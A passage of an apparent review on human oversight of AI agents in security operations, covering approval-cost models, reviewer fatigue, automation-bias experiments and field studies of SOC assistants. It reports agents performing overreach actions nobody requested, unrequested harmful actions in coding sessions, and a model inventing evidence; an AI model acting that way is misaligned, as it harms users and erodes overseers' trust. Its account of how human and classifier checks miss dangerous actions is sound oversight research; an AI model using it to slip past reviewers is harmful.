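So requiring approval for this isolation is reasonable if the team answers within three minutes, but not if it takes up to an hour. Most organisations in Lemon's survey that gave a time would be too slow if approval took as long as the rest of their response. If the extra damage is 5,000 instead of 500 because the next machine holds the backups, the limit is about 39 seconds, which hardly gives a person time to read the request.

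The conclusion reverses for a doubtful alert. If the alert is only 50% likely to be real, acting at once has an expected loss of 500, while the delay adds at most 250, however long it lasts. A reviewer who catches more than half of the mistakes is therefore worth waiting for, even overnight. The same is true when a server is very expensive to isolate. A partial block during the wait also favours asking, because it reduces $L$.

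### A reviewer who gets tired

A person's catch rate $r$ may fall as requests pile up, in which case each new request makes the others less safe. In June 2026, Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated this with 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files. A language model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

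The reviewer's reliability at review number $\ell$ is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A low escalation threshold sends nearly every action to a reviewer, who soon stops paying attention, while a high one lets dangerous actions run without review. At a reviewer capacity of 25, the best compromise was to escalate 64% of the actions, which still let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the system escalated everything. At a capacity of 50, 22% of the dangerous actions got through with the best compromise and 39% when the system escalated everything.

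Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue rather than measuring it. The central result follows largely from that assumption, since a reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing everything. Turan also decided alone which of the 125 actions were dangerous. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately about this (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but that figure doesn't show how much human analysts would disagree. The simulated reviewer never takes a break and makes no mistakes when fresh. Turan acknowledges all of this and presents the result as a reason to run a study with people.

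The percentages therefore don't predict what a real team would miss. The formula is more useful for working out what would happen if fatigue worked roughly this way. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch an average of 87% of the wrong requests when given 50 requests, and 52% when given 110. In the isolation example, asking would cost 58 per request in the first case and 93 in the second, which is close to the 100 for acting without review.

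The act-or-ask rule must account for each request's effect on the rest of the queue, because a request that looks worthwhile by itself can increase the total expected loss. Suppose the reviewer has 50 isolation requests like the one in the example, and the system adds an unnecessary one at the start. The 50 requests each move back one place, which lowers their catch rates by a total of 0.52. Each has a 10% chance of being a mistake that causes a loss of 1,000, so the extra expected loss is 0.52 × 100 = 52, more than the 45 from delay.

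The order of the queue also matters. The formula implies that if the reviewer had seen the 83 dangerous actions in Turan's set first, escalating everything would have let 37% of them through, fewer than the 42% at the best threshold. No real system could sort actions perfectly, but even a rough sort by risk should help when several requests are waiting.

### How often to check a task with many steps

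An agent that investigates an incident or rebuilds a server may take dozens of steps. Checking each one is tedious, but an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate where to put the checks so that the task takes the least time.

The study began with observations of eight people using commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip. When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited for it to redo the rest. The model adds up the time each part of this process takes.

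Suppose a user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and will next check at step $j$. The expected time to finish the task is

$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} g_k + h_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} e_k + V_{m-1}\right)$$

The first term, $c_j$, is the time for the check. $P_{ij}$ is the probability that all steps since the last check are correct, and $V_j$ is the shortest expected time from there to the end. The sum covers the cases where the first error is at step $m$, which has probability $q_{im}$. In these cases, the user inspects each step up to the error ($g_k$) and explains the correction ($h_m$), the agent redoes the steps from the error onwards ($e_k$), and the task continues from the last correct step. A program finds the best next check from every point by working backwards from the final step, where there is always a check.

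One of the test tasks, filling an online shopping cart, shows the trade-off. It has eight steps, the agent gets each one right 87.5% of the time, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The chance of an error in the first four steps is about 41%. If there is one, a check after step four saves the agent from redoing the last four, which would take 80 seconds. The average saving is 33 seconds, so the extra check is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. The check also shortens the search for the error.

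Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checks where the model put them, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks. The benefit came almost entirely from early errors, for which the time fell by about 29%. The time fell by 2% for errors in the middle and rose by 4.5% for late errors.

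The average saving would probably be lower in normal use. Each person did six tasks with a planted error and one without, and the comparison apparently covers only the six with errors. Based on the study's accuracy figures, an agent would complete about a third of these tasks without error, and in those cases extra checks only add time.

A bigger limitation for security is the model's assumption that a user who checks always notices an error. The eight participants in the preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Missed errors make a check less valuable, just as a low $r$ does in the isolation example. If reviewers also tire, adding checks could make them less likely to catch an error at each one.

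The model also accounts only for time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some mistakes cost money or are impossible to reverse, and they suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of how accurate the agent seems. Such a check also has to come before the action, whereas the model's checks come after a step, when the user can still have the agent redo it. In a recovery plan that copies a server's disk, wipes it and reinstalls the software, redoing the wipe takes very little time, so under the model there would be little reason to check there. A person needs to confirm that the copy is complete before the wipe begins.

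## Experiments with human reviewers

Asking a person before an AI system acts helps only if that person catches enough of the errors. Researchers can measure this by showing people deliberately wrong AI advice and counting how many follow it.

A reviewer with automation bias can make two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as isolating a healthy server because an agent called it infected. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, such as leaving an infected server connected after the agent dismissed the alert. People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*.

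### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many companies ask employees to report *phishing* emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening malware. Most reported emails are harmless, and analysts have to find the few that aren't. Microsoft sells an AI agent for this job. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested the agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside the company.

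Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- Control (52 people) saw the emails in random order, without AI.
- Aware (56 people) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, along with its verdicts and short explanations.
- Blind (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as Aware, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails from a set that Microsoft employees had reported. The agent had judged the whole set correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching explanations that fitted them. A malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack wrongly labelled harmless and one harmless email wrongly labelled malicious. Analysts earned $35 to $85 for completing the task in good faith, depending on their speed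 and accuracy.

The table shows how often analysts misjudged each type of email:

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' errors without AI | Analysts' errors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 18% | 12% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |
| "Harmless", correct | 35% | 14% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 17% | 46% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, analysts missed it nearly three times as often as analysts without AI. This is an error of omission, and nobody is likely to look at a dismissed email again.

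The order of the emails may explain part of the increase. The Aware group saw the flagged emails first and may have stopped expecting attacks by the time it reached the mislabelled one, which was among 19 harmless emails. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono compares this rate only for the other two groups.

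Trusting the agent may have been reasonable. Bono had told the Aware group that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. Among the 20 emails labelled harmless, these verdicts prevented about four false alarms per analyst on average and added 0.29 missed attacks. They therefore did more good than harm unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which it easily could be in phishing, since one stolen password can be enough for a break-in.

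Bono also concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The Aware group spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails, which supports this. The error rates are weaker evidence because each analyst saw only one such email. The rise from 48% to 54% could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a rise of about 25 percentage points.

These results also provide measured values for the act-or-ask formula. Aware analysts caught 46% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts and rejected 12% of the correct ones. In the earlier isolation example, a reviewer with those rates would raise the average cost from 100 to 315, mostly by rejecting correct isolations. This is only an illustration, because judging an email is a different task from approving an isolation.

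### What the 6.5-fold gain assumes

The trial's best-known result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. However, the analysts in the trial read every email. Bono calculated the figure afterwards by assuming that they would read only the emails the agent flagged and that the agent would close the rest by itself, as Microsoft's product does. About 83% of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent judged harmless, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations.

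It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. If 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct and it finds 80% of attacks, the gain is 5.0-fold. Bono says these rates are close to Microsoft's internal measurements. With the same rates, if 20% of the emails are malicious instead of about 12%, the gain is 3.1-fold.

The 77% improvement in accuracy has the same limitation. It is an improvement in the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged emails that are real attacks with the share of attacks found. With the less accurate agent, the improvement was 48%, and all of it came from fewer false alarms. Analysts and this agent together found 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for analysts alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

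Analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent mislabelled as harmless. Bono nevertheless argues that they gain little by reading the emails it calls harmless, because they tend to agree with it. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 119 are malicious, and the agent misses 24 of those. Reading the 881 emails it calls harmless would take an analyst about 26 hours and catch 13 more attacks, raising the share found from 70% to 81%. Some companies would surely consider that worth the time.

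### Dangerous commands among routine ones

People who supervise programming agents approve one request after another, nearly all of them harmless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares human reviewers with the classifier that replaces most approval requests in auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

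The testers blocked 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (about 5%). Together they would have blocked 943 (89.6%), so adding the human check would have made almost no difference. At their overall rate, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116, so they and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

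Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the command was randomized, and people who click quickly may also get through more requests. Fatigue can't be the main problem, however. Unlike the simulated reviewer in the previous section, which started out perfect, these testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands from the beginning, so regular breaks would probably not have helped much.

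Anthropic doesn't report the classifier's false-block rate, the share of harmless commands it blocked. This is a serious omission, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it advertises that the mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers weren't risking their own files or projects, so developers on their own computers may well be more careful. But even if those developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only 54%.

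Anthropic's data from actual use suggest the same, but less clearly. Users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported earlier, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. The figures also leave out unflagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm overall.

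Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may disagree with plans more often without seeing any danger in them. But they do read plans, which suggests asking reviewers to decide once on a whole response to an attack instead of on each of ten steps. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand makes sense only if people review them more carefully than the testers did.

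### Rules that postpone the decision

An organisation could avoid many requests by letting people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and shopping. Eleven were part of the assigned task. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were *overreach*, meaning the task didn't call for them. The study had no institutional or employer sponsor, and no ethics board reviewed it.

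One group approved every action. For another group, a model let eight actions run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
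| Model filters the requests | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| People set their own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The participants who set rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred most decisions, and then usually approved the actions. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group asked to approve each action remained statistically significant, but the difference from the model filter did not.

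Participants who set their own rules approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those asked to approve every action. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because people who strongly opposed an action could ban it in advance and never receive the request. But even when the bans count as blocks, 60% of the overreach actions went ahead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes a *customisation bias* that might explain the rest of the gap. People who can adjust a system may trust it too much because they believe its output reflects their own input. Yan did not test this explanation, but participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs.

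Approving overreach was not always a mistake in this study. In the last group, everyone the assistant asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight agreed, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. The study is better evidence about the rules people chose. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without hindering the task, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A SOC that sets most of its actions to "ask" likewise postpones those decisions until the requests arrive, which may be at 3 a.m.

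### West Point cadets and the public

Military training might make people more resistant to bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

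Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice results.

It is unclear how much of this difference comes from military training. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice results didn't remove the difference, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

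Cadets made better use of information about the adviser than the public did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had been extensively tested and trained as when told that it was still being tested, while the public responded almost the same way in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person mattered little to either group, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

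Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The figure is doubtful because the number of rounds in the analysis matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and then received correct advice had no reason to change the answer, but was apparently counted as rejecting the advice.

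### Why the results differ

The table compares how often AI outputs were wrong with how often people went along with the errors:

| Study | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Errors that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | About half | 8% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | About half | 18% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 40% |
| Bono, "malicious" verdicts | 20% | 54% |
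| Bono, "harmless" verdicts | 5% | 46% |
| Anthropic's testers | One command per session | 86% |

People generally accepted more errors when errors were rarer. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this holds in security, reducing hallucinations will also make reviewers worse at catching the remaining ones. The table alone isn't enough to prove this, because the studies differ in nearly everything else. In the group in Yan's study that had a model filter, seven of every ten requests were overreach, and people still approved 46% of the overreach.

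Expertise and stakes probably matter too. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed experiments on AI support for data analysis, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine gave crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that did not find it. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people without a stake in the outcome have little reason to check the AI carefully.

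Microsoft's trial is an important exception because its participants were professional analysts who judged real emails and earned more for accurate work. A false "harmless" verdict still affected them strongly. However, the bonus also rewarded speed, and a missed attack couldn't harm their own employers. Even so, a SOC would be unwise to assume that experienced staff are immune to such errors.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria et al., 2026) studied how language models affect reverse engineering, in which people work out what a program does without its original source code. In the experiment, 24 novices and 24 experts each analyzed two programs, one with a language model's help and one without. With the model's help, novices' understanding improved by about 98% and reached the experts' level. Experts gained almost nothing, and hallucinated vulnerabilities sometimes harmed their work.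 A SOC may therefore benefit greatly from using AI to bring junior analysts up to speed, but it shouldn't expect the same benefit for its senior staff.

An experiment by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also found benefits for non-experts. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 to find intrusions in network data, with and without a language model. With the model, people raised fewer false alarms on the emails and missed fewer attacks in the network data. But they accepted its answers more readily when it sounded certain, and its confident mistakes made their errors worse. Each person judged only three emails or two network samples with the model's help. Everyone in the intrusion test also worked without the model first, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

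The results probably also differ because some tasks took more effort to check. The cadets could compare an aircraft's tail with a picture in seconds. Microsoft's analysts had to open a folder of screenshots, links and attachments for every email and spent about two minutes on each. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when a task has more variables. Images and text are easier to verify, but tired reviewers may look only at what the AI has highlighted, which leads to errors of omission. Checking an agent's claim that it found no related activity is harder still, because the analyst has to repeat the search and think of other searches the agent should have tried.

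### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which showing a recommendation at the start increased reliance on AI, while people who formed a view first relied on it more appropriately and decided more accurately. All the participants in the aircraft experiment answered before they received advice, which may be one reason so few followed it when it was wrong. But Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the order helped.

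Microsoft's results allow a rough estimate of how many missed attacks spot checks of dismissed emails would catch. In the earlier example, analysts who read the 881 "harmless" emails with the agent's verdict attached would catch 13 of the 24 missed attacks. If the verdicts were hidden and the analysts performed like the control group, they would catch about 20, but they would also raise about 300 false alarms instead of 120 and need about 35 hours instead of 26. The extra hours and false alarms are easiest to justify in a small sample used to measure how many attacks the agent misses.

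Independent first verdicts would also make approval by two people more useful. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025), a small exploratory study of 21 master's students, found that those who used a language model gave more uniform answers. If both reviewers consult the same model before deciding, they may both repeat its mistake.

### Explanations

An explanation could help a reviewer notice that a verdict is wrong, or it could make the wrong verdict more convincing. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles in a simulated triage task. Rajhans is a manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, each of whom judged four alerts with every style:

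| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with optional details | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The third style, a *counterfactual*, might state that the alert would have a lower priority if the address were not on a list of known threats. It gives the reviewer a specific fact to check, which could explain the better results, but participants found it the most tiring. Written reasoning was the fastest to use, and novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The difference between the two best styles could be due to chance.

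Rajhans did not include a group without explanations or report separately how people did when the AI was wrong. Participants may have made better decisions because an explanation style persuaded them to accept correct advice, which would not help them catch a hallucination. Ziadeh and Knoche found some studies in which counterfactuals led people to spend more time considering a recommendation, and others in which counterfactuals only added mental work.

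Microsoft's trial gives a clearer reason for caution. Every false "harmless" verdict came with a plausible explanation that did not obviously conflict with the email, and analysts missed 46% of those attacks. A language model can easily write such an explanation for a wrong answer. Explanations that link each claim to a recorded event, like those on the approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, at least give the reviewer something to check.

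### Accountability

Reviewers might also check more carefully if they had to justify their decisions to someone. Ziadeh and Knoche's finding about people with no stake in the result makes this plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. Microsoft's trial came closest by offering a bonus, but every analyst could earn it, so Bono can't tell whether it made them more careful.

Accountability could also make reviews worse, because an analyst who expects blame for a missed attack but not for an unnecessary isolation has a reason to approve every isolation the agent proposes. A SOC could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its reviewers that a colleague will ask them to explain some of their decisions, and planting the same known errors in everyone's queue. It would have to count the correct actions reviewers reject as well as the errors they miss.

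## Studies of security teams at work

Field studies of working SOCs can record what analysts do with AI output when the alerts are real and the analysts have to sign the report. They can't easily count the errors that people miss because, unlike in an experiment, usually nobody knows which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as entry-level analysts in the SOC of a large university and kept notes over about 14 months of fieldwork. They found that copying values from one tool to the next took up much of a shift, while judging the alert took only a small part. They built an agent, the Companion, to do the copying.

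An analyst gives the Companion a *ticket*, the record of one alert. The Companion looks up outside addresses in reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine involved, identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It runs on the SOC's own hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small downloadable model. Its tools can only read data, so it can't close a ticket or isolate a machine.

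Between late April and the end of July 2026, six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets. Their managers had picked them for their experience, and the analysts chose which tickets to give it. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

Analysts ran only three tickets through the system in the first four weeks. They would not accept a written statement that a reputation service had flagged an address, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then made the tools save a screenshot of each page they consulted. Over the next nine weeks, analysts ran the other 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of them. The model writes only text, so it can't fabricate a screenshot. A screenshot therefore proves that the lookup took place, much as Elastic's record of tool calls does, but it doesn't prove that the verdict follows from what the lookup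 found.

### What the analysts changed

Analysts used all or part of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 final reports (91%), but they agreed with its verdict in only 72 cases (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%). The table compares the verdicts. Some of the counts were calculated from the published totals.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst decided "benign" | Analyst decided "uncertain" | Analyst decided "malicious" |
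|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes were to a less serious one. They accepted every "benign" verdict.

Many of these changes look sensible. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students at this university often set them up, and the Companion had no tool that could provide this information. But an attacker can use a tunnel too, and the same local knowledge would then lead an analyst to close a ticket about a real attack.

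Banstola and colleagues argue that their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The analysts' changes do show that they read the reports and were willing to disagree with alarms. The changes show much less about dismissals, because nobody independently investigated the 38 tickets that both the Companion and the analyst classified as benign. Analysts also deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty from 26 reports before filing them, so a colleague who reopened one of those tickets would not learn that the evidence had been unclear.

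The researchers found few outright hallucinations. In one report, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address matched the pattern in the alert and looked like any other finding, and the analyst learned it was made up only by asking where it had come from. In another case, the alert linked to a description of known malware as background, and the Companion reported that malware as if it were on the machine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

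*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a similar mistake by an earlier version of the agent. Given an alert about a possible attack on a database, the agent called it malicious and recommended isolating the machine. When asked to look at the traffic, it found a request for an image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", which had triggered the rule. The evidence had been available all along, but the agent needed an instruction to look at it.

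These are only the errors that somebody noticed. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on 17 of the 108 tickets, and one of those messages exposed the invented address. They may have checked other reports without messaging it, but the logs can't show how carefully.

### How much time it saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They had no measurements of manual work, so they compared recorded times with what the analysts had estimated beforehand:

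| Analyst | Median time with the Companion | Own estimate for manual work |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

The figures support a time saving for A2 and A3 but not clearly for A5, although A5 also reported saving ten minutes per ticket. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. However, analysts may have given it the tickets it was likely to handle well.

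The test of the earlier version did measure manual work, but on only eight tickets, and the people who built the agent did the timing. They handled each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and report a time saving of about 40%. The agent cut the time by 56% when the manual attempt came first but by only 4% when the manual attempt came second, because whoever did the second attempt already knew the case. First attempts took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%. That agrees with the later estimate, though it rests on four tickets for each method.

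Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's instructions. With their own version, the median similarity between the final report and the draft was 98%, compared with 70% with the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign of a better fit and growing trust, but it could also reflect the customisation bias described in the previous section. Near the end of the study, A2 told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." An analyst who feels that way may struggle when the tool fails.

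### Two studies in companies

A related team, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), spent six months with the security staff of a multinational company. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* describes how they worked with 18 people there and built three tools. One turns a plain-English question into a log search. At first, analysts could not easily give it an alert's details, so it filled in generic or invented values.

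This kind of hallucination is easy to overlook because a search containing a machine name that doesn't exist runs normally and returns nothing, so the analyst may conclude that the logs contain no sign of an attack. The triage agents in ALERT-BENCH often dismissed attacks after empty searches, which invented values can also cause. Hahn and colleagues added a separate box for the alert's log data and collected example searches from the analysts, who then used the tool more often. A second tool, which drafts reports on the causes of an incident, has instructions to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing.

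The company's rules also limited what the AI could do. The third tool finds computers that have stopped reporting to the security system, and the researchers wanted it to query internal systems by itself. The group that governs the company's use of AI did not approve this, so analysts continued to supply the data by hand.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), a larger but older study, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, such as what a suspicious command does, and 22% concerned writing or editing text, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). A small group of analysts sent most of the queries.

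Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the important decisions themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* similarly reports that analysts preferred evidence and context to recommendations. But the set-up made this likely, because GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems or the internet and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it could hardly have investigated an alert. Singh and colleagues also studied the analysts' questions rather than the quality of GPT-4's answers. Their results are a useful record of early habits, but they don't show how analysts treat an agent that searches the logs and proposes a verdict.

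### What practitioners hand over and what they keep

Interviews can show why analysts keep some decisions for themselves. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models.

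The security staff studied were most willing to use models to write incident reports, summarise threat intelligence and explain unfamiliar logs. Many also used them to write scripts or log searches. Most rejected them for core decisions, such as detecting an attack or analysing an incident. One objection was that the same input may not always produce the same alarm, and another was that a general model lacks information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers made at night.

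Accountability was another concern. A security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager or the vendor would be responsible if a company lost its data to ransomware because a model made a mistake. He expected customers to want a person to answer for it.

Some disagreed. One analyst thought acting too late was riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a model to triage alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. He considered automation unavoidable with so many alerts.

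Earlier studies of SOCs found that staff complained mostly about false alarms. The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried more about missed attacks, because analysts who rely too much on a model may accept a false "harmless" verdict. One manager said this over-reliance could develop gradually, with people skipping a check because the model works well, then skipping another, until the model is making decisions nobody meant to give it. A few participants admitted they didn't always verify the output themselves.

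The interviewers may have strengthened this worry by asking participants to rate a list of five risks that included over-reliance. But participants had raised concerns of their own before they saw the list.

Many participants wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, but across a whole queue it brings back the old problem of too many alarms.

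They proposed many other safeguards, but had put few of the technical ones into practice:

| Proposed safeguard | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| A person checks the output before it takes effect | Described as standing practice, though a few admitted skipping checks |
| Two people approve a new response plan | An established principle that some wanted to extend to AI |
| A second model checks the first | Mostly an idea |
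| Retrieval from the organisation's own documents | Mentioned in almost every interview, used by one participant |
| Further training on security data | Used by nobody, for lack of data and expertise |
| Running models on the organisation's own computers | Widely recommended, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models at work |
| Explanations with sources | Wanted by many, though some warned that a wrong answer can also sound convincing |

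Participants also recommended training and clear policies. At one company, employees got around the policy by sending work data to their private email accounts and pasting it into ChatGPT.

Thurner and colleagues found that many participants planned to use more AI anyway, because they felt competitors and attackers left them no choice. The sample came mostly from Western Europe and partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is.

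### What the SANS surveys found

Two surveys from 2026 give larger numbers. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published both.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 people who work in security operations. 79% said they use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% said they have made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use them without one, so each analyst may decide separately what to ask and what to check. Horizon3.ai, a security vendor, sponsored one copy of the report, and Dataminr's copy lists Dataminr as a sponsor too.

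*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 security and IT professionals. Some 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Their main complaints were false alarms, trouble recognising new kinds of attack, and hallucinations. About two thirds said that an AI tool had misdirected their team at least once in the past 12 months, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The security company Backslash sponsored this copy of the report, and Bromiley works for another, Prophet Security.

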